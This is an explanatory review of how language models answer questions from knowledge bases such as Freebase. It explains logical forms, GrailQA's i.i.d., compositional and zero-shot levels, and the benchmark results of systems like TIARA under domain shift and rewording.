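# Robustness of Language Models in Knowledge-Base Question Answering under Domain Shift, Rewording and Dataset Transfer

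## What does a language model do when it answers from a knowledge base?

Knowledge-base question answering (KBQA) is the task of answering an ordinary-language question from a knowledge base (KB), a large store of facts in a fixed format. To query a KB directly, a person has to write in a formal language such as SPARQL and know the names the KB uses for things. KBQA systems spare people that work. In the most common design, a language model translates the question into a formal query, called the logical form, and a database program runs the query and returns the result as the answer. The model does not need to remember the fact, but if it writes a wrong query, the program may return nothing or the answer to a different question.

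A language model's accuracy is high when the questions resemble those in its training data. It falls when the questions cover other subjects, are worded differently, or come from a dataset built differently. This is because of what the model translates the questions into and how many places the translation can go wrong.

### Entities, relations and schema

A KB consists of facts, each of which links one thing to another thing, or to a value, by a named relation. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representation Mapping for Relation Detection in Knowledge Base Question Answering*, give the example ⟨Mark Mifsud, people.person.place_of_birth, Malta⟩. Mark Mifsud and Malta are entities, place_of_birth is a relation, and person is a class, or type of thing. Dates, numbers and other plain values are literals. Classes and relations make up the KB's schema, or vocabulary, and each one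 is called a schema item.

*Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021) defines a knowledge base (KB) as an ontology O ⊆ C × R × C, which specifies the classes each relation may connect, and a set of facts M ⊆ E × R × (C ∪ E ∪ L). Here C is the set of classes, R the relations, E the entities and L the literals.

Most of the research uses Freebase, a public, hand-curated KB that is no longer updated. Gu and colleagues put it at 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Its better-kept part, Freebase Commons, has 86 domains (subject areas such as spaceflight or music), 2,038 classes and 6,265 relations. Counts vary a good deal with the version and with what one includes. *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2016) reports 24,000 classes and 65,000 relations for the June 2013 release, but only 596 million facts. On any count, the vocabulary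 is far larger than that of an ordinary relational database, which has a few dozen table and column names according to the survey *Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Gu, Pahuja and colleagues, 2022). The schema is also a poor guide to which facts exist, according to the survey, because Freebase allows more than a thousand relations for a person and any particular person has only a few of them.

### One question, step by step

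*Distribution Shifts Are Bottlenecks* (Shu and Yu, 2023), the central study of how fragile these systems are, gives a worked example that shows every intermediate result. The question is "dark sun: wake of the ravager was designed by what video game designer?"

The system first does entity linking, which here means matching the words "dark sun: wake of the ravager" to the entity of that name. This is easy because the question uses the full title. Gu and colleagues discuss a harder question, "What is the belief of Mo?", which is about the Mo religion, although the most popular entity called Mo is the state of Missouri. Because a linking error carries through to every later step, researchers sometimes give the system the correct entities, called oracle entities, so that linking errors don't affect the score.

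Next, a smaller model called a retriever scores Freebase's thousands of schema items against the question and keeps ten classes and ten relations as candidates. For the Dark Sun question, the classes include cvg.cvg_designer and cvg.computer_videogame ("cvg" is the domain of computer video games). The relations include the correct one, cvg.cvg_designer.games_designed, and a similar but wrong one, cvg.computer_videogame.developer. If the right relation is missing from the list, the language model has to produce its exact name without help. The system also gives it five ready-made logical forms that involve the linked entity.

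From all this the model writes the logical form, here as an S-expression, a notation of nested brackets. With [entity] standing for the linked game, it reads:

`(AND cvg.cvg_designer (JOIN cvg.cvg_designer.games_designed [entity]))`

Execution works from the inside out. A relation is a set of pairs, in this case (designer, game). JOIN keeps the pairs whose second member is Dark Sun and returns their first members, the game's designers. AND intersects that set with the class of video game designers. The result is the set {x : x ∈ cvg_designer and (x, Dark Sun) ∈ games_designed}. In practice, a program converts the S-expression into SPARQL, and the database returns the members of the set.

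A few other functions cover most of what people ask. COUNT gives the size of a set, ARGMAX and ARGMIN pick the member with the largest or smallest value, LT, LE, GT and GE compare values with a number, and R reverses the pairs of a relation. These functions can be nested freely. For example, Gu and colleagues write a request for theaters with a capacity of at least 10,000 that staged something produced by Bob Boyett as `(AND Theater (AND (GE capacity 10000) (JOIN staged_here (JOIN producer Bob_Boyett))))`.

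One of the five ready-made forms for the Dark Sun question finds the designers of Dark Sun and then the games they designed. Its syntax is correct, and it returns a list of games. The 2022 survey calls a query well-formed if it runs without error and faithful if it also returns something. This query is both, but it answers a different question from the one asked. The database can't detect the mismatch because it receives only the query.

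### Generating or ranking, fine-tuning or prompting

A model can arrive at a logical form in two ways, and Gu and colleagues built both from the same network. Given a question q, the network assigns a logical form a, made of the symbols y₁ … yₙ, the probability

p(a | q) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, q).

When the network generates a logical form, it outputs one symbol at a time until it produces a stop symbol. When it ranks logical forms instead, a program first lists every form within two relations of a linked entity, with or without a count operation applied. The network then scores each form as a whole, and the system selects the one with the highest score.

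An advantage of ranking is that each candidate comes from a path that exists in the KB, but the list of candidates can miss the right logical form. It contains the right form for only about 80% of the questions in GrailQA, the dataset that Gu and colleagues built, and extending the search to three relations yields too many candidates to score. A question such as "which chemical element was first discovered?" names no entity, so there is no starting point for listing candidates. A generator can write any of these queries, but it can also write a path that no fact in the KB supports. Gu and colleagues reduce that risk by limiting the generator's vocabulary to schema items within two steps of the linked entities, though the query may still return no answer. Later systems often combine the two methods. TIARA, the system that Shu and Yu build on, retrieves promising logical forms and schema items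 and gives them to a generator as context.

A separate choice is how the model learns the task. Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further on questions paired with their logical forms. Shu and Yu do this with T5, a text-to-text model that is small by present standards. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt. The Dark Sun question comes from one such prompt, written for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. A keyword search picks solved questions that resemble the new one, five of them in the main experiment, and each appears with its candidates and its correct logical form. The prompt ends with the new question, "worldofwarcraft is the creation of which video game designer?", followed by its own candidates and a blank. The correct completion is the Dark Sun logical form with a different game filled in.

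In-context learning requires no fine-tuning, but a model that has learned mostly from ordinary text then has to use Freebase's vocabulary with only what fits into one prompt to guide it. Whether fine-tuned or prompted, the models in this design use single-pass generation, meaning they write the whole logical form at once without seeing what any part of it would return.

### How researchers score the answers

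Exact match (EM), one of two measures that recur throughout the research, is the share of questions for which the predicted logical form is equivalent to the reference one. Gu and colleagues test equivalence by converting both forms into graphs and checking whether the graphs have the same structure and labels, so the order of the brackets does not matter.

F1 compares the answers and ignores the query. Suppose three people designed a game, and the model's query returns two of them and nobody else. Precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, is 2/2 = 1. Recall, the share of correct answers that the query returned, is 2/3. F1 is their harmonic mean:

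F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8.

EM for the same question is 0, since two queries that return different sets cannot be equivalent. The measures can also differ when the answer is perfect. If a question asks who designed a game, and the same person also developed it, a query with the developer relation returns the right name, so F1 is 1 but EM is 0. The same mistake may well give a wrong answer for another game. EM is therefore the better sign that the model translated the question correctly, and F1 is closer to what a user would notice.

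### Why training questions run out

Nobody can write training questions for everything a KB of this size can answer. SimpleQuestions, one of the largest human-written collections, has 108,442 questions, but Wu and colleagues count 1,837 relations in it, or 27% of the 6,700 in the subset of Freebase the questions come from. GrailQA, which was designed to cover as much as possible, includes 3,720 relations, or about 59% of those in Freebase Commons.

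Questions can combine relations, and 6,265 relations form some 39 million ordered pairs, even without a third relation, a comparison or a count. Most of these pairs make no sense because the first relation leads to a class of thing that the second doesn't apply to. For example, a relation that leads to a rocket engine can't be followed by "place of birth". GrailQA's 4,969 distinct patterns of logical form are still only a small sample of the combinations that do make sense.

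Gu and colleagues argue that the true distribution of users' questions is hard to capture, which makes it hard to limit training data to the small, popular part of the KB that users might ask about. A team could annotate the questions a deployed system receives, but the system would keep failing on each new kind of question until the annotators caught up. Su and colleagues doubt that search logs would solve the problem, because people have learned what search engines can handle and mostly ask simple things, so the logs partly reflect the limits of earlier technology. This seems right, though it leaves open how often users of a real system would ask questions outside the training data.

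### Distribution shift and the three levels

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Gu and colleagues sort test questions by how much their logical forms differ from the training data. Let S be the set of all schema items, which for them includes functions such as COUNT and GE. Let S_train be the set of items that occur in the training questions, and S_q the set of items in the logical form of a test question q. A test set Q then belongs to one of three levels.

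- **I.i.d. level** (for "independent and identically distributed"): for every q in Q, S_q ⊆ S_train, and the test questions follow the training distribution. If the training data has plenty of questions about where people were born, "where was Mark Mifsud born?" is at this level even if Mark Mifsud is new to the model.
- **Compositional level:** for every q in Q, S_q ⊆ S_train, but the logical form of q does not occur in training. The model has met Theater, capacity, staged_here, producer and GE in various training questions, and now has to combine them all in the Bob Boyett query.
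- **Zero-shot level:** for every q in Q, there is an s ∈ S_q with s ∈ S \ S_train. Gu and colleagues cite "Which video game engine is the previous version of Frostbite 2?", from a domain that their training questions leave out. The query needs the relation successor_engine, since the answer is the engine whose successor is Frostbite 2. Their ranking model chose predecessor_engine.

These definitions don't depend on entities, literals or wording. A question at the i.i.d. level can still use a phrase that appears in no training question, which is a separate source of error.

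Jiang and Usbeck (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, find the definitions unclear. They object that the original paper presents the levels as if each built on the one before, when they are independent, and they claim that GrailQA does not follow its own definition. They instead label a question i.i.d. if a training question has the same set of schema items, zero-shot if any of its items is new, and compositional otherwise. This test is easy to run on any dataset that comes with queries, but it is coarser than the definitions it replaces because a set does not record how its items fit together. For example, questions about somebody's parents and somebody's grandparents can both use "parents" as their only relation. If the training data contains the parents question, the test would label the grandparents question i.i.d. even though its logical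 form is new. Shu and Yu keep the levels of Gu and colleagues.

### How the four main datasets came about

Four datasets supply most of the evidence on robustness. Shu and Yu use them in these sizes:

| Dataset | Training | Validation | Test | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 44,337 | 6,763 | 13,231 | Logical forms, then crowdsourced wording |
| GraphQuestions | 2,381 | none | 2,395 | Logical forms, then crowdsourced wording |
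| WebQSP | 3,097 | none | 1,638 | Google search suggestions |
| SimpleQuestions-Balance | 75,819 | 11,141 | 21,483 | Single facts, then human wording |

GraphQuestions is the older of the two datasets that begin with the query. Su and colleagues used a program that picked a random class, attached relations to it one by one, sometimes added a function, and filled the open slots with entities. The program removed parts that did not change the answer. It also estimated how common each query was by multiplying the web frequencies of its entities, classes and relations, and discarded the rarest, such as a request for the great-great-grandparents of Ernest Solvay. Graduate students screened the remaining queries and wrote one question for each, and 160 crowd workers reworded them. This produced 5,166 questions from only 500 queries.

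Su and colleagues split the dataset in half by query, so that all wordings of one query fall on the same side. Gu and colleagues list the dataset as a test of the compositional level, while Shu and Yu list it as a test of both the compositional and the zero-shot level. Shu and Yu's description seems more accurate, because the 500 queries use 596 different relations, so most relations can hardly appear in both halves. By Shu and Yu's count, 98% of the test questions contain an unseen schema item.

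GrailQA applies the same method on a larger scale, with 64,331 questions. Its logical forms have up to four relations and at most one function. Graduate students rejected about one in seven logical forms because no real person would plausibly ask them, and wrote one question for each of the rest. Crowd workers then produced five accepted rewordings of each question, while other workers checked the rewordings for meaning and fluency. In all, 6,685 people took part. Finally, a program swapped in other entities and the names people commonly use for them. Gu and colleagues manually checked a sample and found an overall error rate of 5.6%. Some of the wording is still stiff, as in "john oliver la gorce was the editor on the editor for what journal?", which reads like a query put into prose.

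GrailQA's split makes it especially useful for studying distribution shift. Gu and colleagues held out 5 domains for validation and 10 for test, and no training question involves them. Questions from these domains, all at the zero-shot level, make up half of the validation and test sets, while compositional and i.i.d. questions make up a quarter each. Because Gu and colleagues chose these proportions, an overall GrailQA score does not estimate how well a system would do with real users, whose mix of questions is unknown. The scores by level are more informative, and they differ widely.

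WebQSP's questions are based on what people type into Google. They come from an earlier dataset, WebQuestions, and *Enhanced vectors for top-k document retrieval in Question Answering* (2022) describes the crawl that produced it. The crawler started with "Where was Barack Obama born?", removed part of the question, collected Google's suggestions for filling the gap, and repeated this with each suggestion until it had visited a million questions. Crowd workers answered a random 100,000 of them from Freebase pages, and WebQuestions contains those on which at least two workers agreed. Yih and colleagues later wrote logical forms for 4,737 questions and, according to Su and colleagues, found only 66% of the crowd's answers completely correct. The questions are short and mostly simple, but their queries can be more complex. *Easy-to-Hard* (2019) points out that Freebase uses intermediate nodes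 for facts with several participants, so a plain question may need two relations where a reader would expect one.

SimpleQuestions-Balance is a new split of SimpleQuestions, a dataset in which people wrote a question for each of many single Freebase facts. Models did so well on the original that some researchers called it nearly solved. Wu and colleagues noticed that only 161 of its 21,687 test questions (0.74%) involved a relation absent from training. They redrew the split so that the test set has 10,766 questions with relations seen in training and 10,717 with unseen ones. Their main test assumes the entity has been linked correctly and scores only the choice of relation, so it measures one step of the pipeline and not the final answer.

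## How much accuracy is lost on domains absent from training?

TIARA (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), the best fine-tuned system on GrailQA's test set in mid-2022, uses T5-base, with 220 million parameters, as its generator. It scored an F1 of 90.6 at the i.i.d. level, 76.5 at the compositional level and 73.9 at the zero-shot level, where questions come from domains that no training question covers. Its F1 was 16.7 points lower on these unseen domains than on familiar questions, and its shortfall from a perfect score was nearly three times as large.

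The table gives test F1 for TIARA and four other models of the time. Gu and colleagues call their generating model Transduction and their ranking model Ranking. *RnG-KBQA* (Ye, Yavuz and colleagues, 2021) combines the two methods. Its ranker passes its five best candidates to a T5 generator, which copies, repairs or extends them. ReTraCk, also from 2021, gives its generator 100 classes and 150 relations from the schema for each question.

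| Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Drop from i.i.d. to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| Ranking | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 | 11.3 |
| ReTraCk | 87.5 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 35.0 |
| RnG-KBQA | 89.0 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 19.8 |
| TIARA | 90.6 | 76.5 | 73.9 | 16.7 |

Ranking has the smallest drop, but probably only because its i.i.d. score was already low. Its candidate lists are incomplete, and its entity linker was weaker than those of the later systems. ReTraCk, by contrast, came within 1.5 points of RnG-KBQA on familiar questions but fell almost 17 points behind it on new domains, a gap that an ordinary i.i.d. test would not have shown.

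EM falls further than F1 on new domains. TIARA's EM dropped from 87.8 at the i.i.d. level to 68.0 at the zero-shot level, and the gap between its F1 and EM grew from 2.8 points to 5.9. More of its F1 on new domains therefore comes from queries that differ from the reference but still return some or all of the right answers.

The i.i.d. score is an inflated baseline. GrailQA has about 13 questions for each pattern of logical form, and the i.i.d. test questions are a random sample, so most of them probably differ from some training question only in the entity or the wording. The two harder levels remove this overlap, so part of the drop is not due to unfamiliar vocabulary. TIARA loses only another 2.6 points between the compositional level, where the pattern is new but the schema items are familiar, and the zero-shot level. This comparison is also imperfect, because Gu and colleagues' split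 does not match the levels for complexity. On GrailQA's validation set, TIARA's F1 falls from 85.6 for logical forms with one relation to 75.8 for two and 48.5 for three.

Scores are much lower on GraphQuestions than on GrailQA. Ranking reached an F1 of 25.0 on GraphQuestions, compared with 21.5 for the best earlier model. When Shu and Yu ran TIARA on the dataset, it reached 37.9, about half its zero-shot score on GrailQA. With a 2015 copy of Freebase instead of the 2013 one, it reached 41.2. GraphQuestions has a small training set, and Shu and Yu count 87% of the schema items in its test set as unseen, compared with 17% for GrailQA. A GrailQA question counts as zero-shot if it needs even one unseen schema item, so the rest of its logical form can be familiar.

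### Search and matching

Gu and colleagues give two reasons why new schema items are hard. The first is the size of the search space. If every test question resembles the training questions, a model can ignore all the classes and relations absent from training, but if questions can come from any domain, it has to consider the KB's whole vocabulary. The second is the difficulty of matching words to schema items, which they call language-ontology alignment. A model trained on many questions about birthplaces can memorize that "born" corresponds to place_of_birth, but for a relation that never occurred in training, it has to rely on the relation's name alone.

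To test the matching, Gu and colleagues changed how the model represents words. BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary text, gives a word a different vector (a list of numbers) depending on the words around it. They fed BERT the question together with schema items, in batches because BERT can read at most 512 word pieces at a time. They represented a relation such as architecture.venue.capacity by the average of BERT's vectors for "architecture", "venue" and "capacity", so the representation also depends on the question. In the comparison models, they used GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word.

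To test the search, they switched off vocabulary pruning, the rule that keeps the generator to schema items near the linked entities. Ranking does not use it. These are the F1 scores on the test set:

| Model | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transduction | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Transduction without pruning | 42.7 | 30.0 | 23.4 |
| Transduction with GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
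| Transduction with GloVe, without pruning | 49.1 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| Ranking | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranking with GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

Replacing BERT with GloVe cuts Transduction's zero-shot F1 from 29.3 to 3.1 but barely changes its i.i.d. score. Ranking's i.i.d. score is slightly higher with GloVe. For familiar relations, the training examples seem to be enough for the model to learn which phrases match which relations, whichever vectors it uses.

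When the matching fails, a model can choose a relation it saw in training instead of the correct one. For example, "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?" comes from american_football, a domain absent from training, and needs the relation american_football.football_game.home_team. Transduction with BERT found this relation, but with GloVe it chose sports.sports_team.arena_stadium, which links a team to its stadium and did occur in training. Gu and colleagues report that GloVe-based models often make this kind of error, and BERT-based models much less often.

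Ranking with BERT can still choose the wrong relation in an unseen domain. In the Frostbite 2 question, it found the right domain but mapped "previous version" to predecessor_engine instead of successor_engine. Matching a phrase to a relation name with a similar meaning isn't enough here, because the model also has to identify the relation's direction.

A weakness of the ablation is that swapping BERT for GloVe changes more than the sensitivity to context. BERT adds a network of 110 million parameters, which Gu and colleagues fine-tuned, but they kept the GloVe vectors fixed because tuning them made the results slightly worse. They also say that the field lacks a deeper understanding of why BERT helps so much. Still, results on SimpleQuestions-Balance are consistent with the ablation. Shu and Yu report that an older recurrent network, HR-BiLSTM, ranked the right relation first for 93.5% of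 questions with seen relations and 33.0% of those with unseen ones. For BERT, the figures were 85.8% and 81.5%.

The evidence on search is less direct. Switching off pruning lowers Transduction's F1 by about a fifth at every level, so in this test a larger vocabulary hurts performance on familiar questions as much as on unfamiliar ones. Gu and colleagues rely more on comparing their two models. Ranking draws its candidates from facts that exist around the linked entity, whereas pruning uses only the schema, which rules out much less. Ranking's lead over Transduction grows from 13.1 points at the i.i.d. level to 26.4 at the zero-shot level. With GloVe the zero-shot lead is 30.7 points, so a short list of real paths compensates for much of the poor matching. The two causes are therefore hard to separate, because a model with fewer relations to choose from doesn't have to match as precisely.

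### A fine-tuned model cannot guess names it has not seen

T5, like BERT, was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, but this was not enough for it to handle new domains by itself. Shu and colleagues tested this by retraining TIARA with parts of its input removed and scoring it on the validation set. When T5 received only the question and the linked entities, with no constraints on its output, it reached an F1 of 86.7 at the i.i.d. level, 57.7 at the compositional level and 2.3 at the zero-shot level.

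The zero-shot F1 of 2.3 is understandable, because the name of a class or relation has to be exactly right, and a model that has never seen Freebase's name for something can only guess. Asked to "find the smallest possible unit of resistivity", one version of TIARA wrote measurement_unit.unit_of_resistance_unit, a class that does not exist. Constrained decoding prevents this kind of error by permitting, at each step, only symbols that continue the name of a real class or relation. On its own it raised the zero-shot F1 from 2.3 to just 7.8, because the model can still choose a real name that is wrong for the question.

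Showing the model the names of ten retrieved classes and ten retrieved relations raised the zero-shot F1 to 54.2. Adding the ready-made logical forms, which completes the system, raised it further to 80.7. Together, the same three additions raised the i.i.d. score by only 4.5 points, from 86.7 to 91.2.

The ready-made forms matter because a list of relations does not show which ones apply to the entity. When asked to "name the system that has decimetre as a measurement unit", TIARA without these forms picked substance_units, which has no link to decimetre in Freebase. The full system picked length_units.

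Shu and colleagues also tested the top-ranked ready-made form without a generator. It scored 76.7 at the i.i.d. level, 60.7 at the compositional level and 76.3 at the zero-shot level, so the ranker was almost as good on new domains as on familiar ones. The generator added 14.5 points at the i.i.d. level but only 4.4 at the zero-shot level, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the two levels. Ye and colleagues likewise found that their generation step helped least with unseen relations, which they say are hard to generate. This suggests that part of the apparent loss on new domains is an advantage that fine-tuning gives on familiar ones.

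### Where in the pipeline the loss arises

If a fine-tuned generator depends on retrieved names, it will usually get a question wrong when the retriever misses the right name. Shu and colleagues measured recall for each of TIARA's retrieval steps, meaning the share of needed items that the step finds. The figures are for the validation set, and the last row gives the final F1 on the same questions.

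| Step | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the words that name an entity | 98.3 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Right classes among the top ten | 99.6 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| Right relations among the top ten | 97.9 | 93.7 | 88.7 |
| Final F1 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 |

The retriever misses 2.1% of the needed relations at the i.i.d. level and 11.3% at the zero-shot level. These misses do not translate directly into lost F1, since one question can involve several misses and a ready-made logical form can supply a relation missing from the retrieved list. But they are frequent enough to explain much of the 10.5 points of F1 that TIARA loses between these levels. On GraphQuestions, where Shu and Yu measured the same retriever, relation recall is only 67.1%, which explains much of why scores there are low.

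Retrieving more relations does not ensure that the needed ones are found. ReTraCk retrieves 150 relations per question, compared with TIARA's ten, but still finds only 84.3% of the needed ones at the zero-shot level. TIARA's retriever encodes the question and the schema item together, while ReTraCk's encodes them separately and then compares the results.

At the compositional level, by contrast, TIARA retrieves 93.7% of the relations, yet its F1 is lower than at the zero-shot level. Most of that loss must arise later, when the model assembles the logical form. *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined this stage by having TIARA's generator list the schema items for each reasoning step before writing the logical form. Among multi-step questions where the generator listed a wrong item, the first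 mistake came in the first step 74.1% of the time, and 99.2% of those cases ended in a wrong logical form. The paper's own method, which delays the choice of schema items, raised compositional F1 by 2.86 points over TIARA, a modest gain given how rarely the generator recovered from a first-step mistake.

Two groups also read through individual errors. Gu and colleagues examined 100 questions that Ranking got wrong:

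- In 34%, the list of candidates did not contain the right logical form.
- In 33%, entity linking failed. In "After apr. the 2nd, 2009, which song was added to RB?", for example, the system did not recognise "RB" as the video game Rock Band.
- In 26%, the model chose the wrong relation. About a fifth of these mistakes came from misjudging what type of thing the question asked for, such as an album instead of a soundtrack.
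- The other 7% were mostly smaller slips, such as an unwanted count.

Shu and Yu examined 50 wrong logical forms from a larger version of TIARA that was also trained on synthetic questions. Entity linking accounted for 48% of the errors and wrong structure for 26%. In another 16%, the model chose the wrong schema item even though the right one was among the retrieved candidates. The remaining 10% involved ambiguous questions or flawed reference answers. An earlier check of 50 errors from the original TIARA found nearly the same breakdown, with 46% due to entity linking. None of these categories clearly covers questions whose relation the retriever missed, which is odd because such misses are common at the zero-shot level.

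Entity linking is therefore the largest single source of error in TIARA, but this doesn't show that it causes the loss on new domains. Shu and Yu report that 15 of their 24 entity-linking errors (62.5%) were at the zero-shot level. Zero-shot questions make up half of the validation set and, based on the model's EM at each level, should account for about 54% of its errors of all kinds, or 13 out of 24. The difference of two questions is too small to show that entity-linking errors are more concentrated at the zero-shot level than errors in general.

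Experiments that replaced one part of the linker at a time are more informative. A linker first finds the words that name an entity, then chooses among the entities with that name. Ye and colleagues improved the second step. The original linker chose the most popular entity, so for "the music video stronger was directed by whom?" it would select a song by Kanye West. The new linker compares the question with each candidate's relations, and only the Britney Spears video "Stronger" has a relation for a director. This change raised RnG-KBQA's overall F1 on the test set from 67.4 to 74.4. The gain was fairly even across the levels, at 7.2 points for i.i.d. questions, 8.0 for compositional and 6.2 for zero-shot.

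Shu and colleagues built a detector that scores every stretch of words in the question, up to a maximum length, as a possible name. Compared with the standard tool, it raised the recall of names from 87.5% to 92.2% at the zero-shot level and made almost no difference at the i.i.d. level. TIARA's F1 rose by 3.4 points at the zero-shot level, 1.2 at the i.i.d. level and 0.1 at the compositional level. So choosing between entities with the same name is a problem everywhere, while spotting the name is harder in new domains. Even the improved detector missed "volt per metre" in "what is the unit of volt per metre?", a phrase that does not resemble the name of a person or a film.

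### The choice of held-out domains

TIARA and RnG-KBQA both do worse at the zero-shot level than at the compositional level on the test set, but better on the validation set.

| Model | Compositional, test | Compositional, validation | Zero-shot, test | Zero-shot, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 53.9 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| RnG-KBQA | 71.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| TIARA | 76.5 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 80.7 |

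All three models score higher on the validation set at the zero-shot level and lower at the compositional level, while their i.i.d. scores on the two sets differ by less than a point. The models are built differently, so this pattern most likely comes from the questions. Researchers tune their models on the validation set, which can inflate its scores, but tuning would probably have raised the i.i.d. scores as well.

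TIARA loses 16.7 points between the i.i.d. and zero-shot levels on GrailQA's test set, but only 10.5 on the validation set. The two sets hold out different domains, and the validation domains were evidently easier. An average over five or ten of Freebase Commons' 86 domains is also weak evidence about any particular new domain, so TIARA's loss on an unfamiliar subject could easily fall outside this range. GrailQA alone is also not enough to establish whether new schema items are generally harder than new combinations.

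*GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be the best fine-tuned scores of 2026. Its model, which runs each step on the KB, reaches an F1 of 93.8 at the i.i.d. level, 87.0 at the compositional level and 88.7 at the zero-shot level. For comparison, TIARA scores 91.2, 74.8 and 80.7 on the validation set.

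## Does rewording a question change the answer?

The i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot levels describe logical forms, not wording. But people ask for the same fact in many ways, and a KBQA system should turn all of them into the same query. One group of questions in GraphQuestions, for example, asks how many works Fresh Air has reviewed. Its wordings include "how many works did fresh air review?", "what is the total amount of works reviewed by fresh air?" and "fresh air has reviewed how many different works?" All three have the same logical form, which begins with COUNT. If a model recognises the count in "how many" but not in "total amount", it will return a list of works for the second wording and a number for the other two.

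### Two measures of consistency

Gu and colleagues measure consistency by grouping related questions and calculating an upper and a lower bound on accuracy. For the upper bound, they count every question in a group as correct if the model answers at least one correctly. For the lower bound, they count every question in a group as wrong if the model gets at least one wrong. The model's actual accuracy lies between the bounds, and a narrow gap means that the model is consistent.

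Shu and Yu instead calculate how much the F1 score varies within a paraphrase set, a group of differently worded questions that share a logical form or its template. They take the standard deviation of the scores in each set and average it over all n sets:

Std_F1 = (1/n) Σᵢ √( (1/m) Σⱼ (F1ᵢⱼ − μᵢ)² )

Here m is the number of questions in a set, F1ᵢⱼ is the score on question j of set i, and μᵢ is the mean score for set i. The formula for EM is the same.

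Suppose a model answers the Fresh Air question correctly in three wordings out of four, so that its scores are 1, 1, 0, 1. The mean is 0.75. The squared difference from the mean is 0.0625 for each correct answer and 0.5625 for the wrong one. The four squared differences average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The upper bound for this set is 1 and the lower bound is 0.

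Now suppose the model fails on all four wordings and scores 0 on each. The standard deviation is 0, the same as for a model that answers all four correctly, so the deviation is only informative alongside the F1 score. The bounds distinguish the two cases, since both bounds are 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

The bounds have a different weakness in that they depend on group size. A pattern in GrailQA has about 13 questions on average. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, independently of the others, it would get all 13 right only about 25% of the time. With a 20% chance per question, it would still get at least one right about 95% of the time. A wide gap between the bounds can therefore be partly due to large groups.

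Gu and colleagues supplied oracle entities when they applied the bounds to GrailQA. The gap between the bounds was generally narrower for models with BERT than for models with GloVe's fixed word vectors. Outside the i.i.d. level, Ranking had a higher upper bound with GloVe than with BERT, despite much lower accuracy with GloVe. Gu and colleagues conclude that GloVe's main problem is its lack of robustness to variation. This is plausible, but a model that answers erratically is also more likely to get a question in a large group right by chance, which raises the upper bound.

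The test also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because neither of its two versions changes the wording while keeping the entities fixed. In one version, the questions in a group differ only in their entities, because a model that can answer where Trump Tower is should also be able to answer the same question about a small hotel chain. In the other version, both the entities and the wording vary.

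### How much the scores vary on GrailQA

Shu and Yu report the standard deviation on GrailQA's validation set for several models. The table compares the original, fine-tuned TIARA with prompted GPT-3.5-turbo.

| | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA, deviation of F1 | 0.017 | 0.203 | 0.181 | 0.066 |
| GPT-3.5, deviation of F1 | 0.023 | 0.281 | 0.247 | 0.091 |
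| TIARA, F1 | 91.2 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| GPT-3.5, F1 | 85.5 | 64.6 | 74.4 | 74.8 |

For both models, the deviation is more than ten times as large at the two harder levels as at the i.i.d. level. This suggests that a model handles varied wording much better when it has trained on the logical form or has seen similar solved examples.

However, the contrast is probably exaggerated, because many i.i.d. sets likely contain only one question, and a single score has a deviation of 0 whatever the model does. The overall deviation is an average over sets, and it is so low that about 70% of the sets must be i.i.d., even though only a quarter of the questions are. The i.i.d. sets must therefore be about a seventh of the size of the others on average. This fits how Gu and colleagues split the data, since they drew the i.i.d. questions at random and held out whole patterns for the other levels.

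The comparison between the two models is more reliable because both answered the same questions. GPT-3.5 has the larger deviation at every level, and its lower accuracy explains only a small part of the difference. For a mean score of μ, the deviation can't exceed √(μ(1 − μ)). At the compositional level, this maximum is about 0.43 for TIARA and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. TIARA's deviation is 47% of its maximum and GPT-3.5's is 59%. At the zero-shot level, the figures are 46% and 57%.

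One possible reason is that a keyword search picks the solved examples in the prompt, so rewording a question can also change which examples GPT-3.5 receives. Shu and Yu did not test how large this effect is.

A bigger problem is that GrailQA's paraphrase sets vary more than the wording. Shu and Yu's example set includes both the question about John Oliver La Gorce's journal and "with which journal did don slater serve as editor on the editor in chief?" These questions name different people and job titles, and their logical forms match only if one ignores the entities.

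Gu and colleagues generated the dataset from patterns, each with a pool of wordings and a pool of logical forms with different entities filled in. To make a question, a program drew one item from each pool. It then divided the chosen wording's weight by 10 and the chosen logical form's weight by 2, which made a repeated wording especially unlikely. But each pattern has only about six wordings on average, so most wordings occur with more than one choice of entities.

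If TIARA fails to link Don Slater but links John Oliver La Gorce, the deviation rises just as it would if the phrasing had caused the error. Shu and Yu did not use oracle entities here, and entity linking accounts for nearly half of TIARA's errors on this dataset. The GrailQA figures are therefore best understood as the variation within a question template from all causes, with an unknown share coming from wording.

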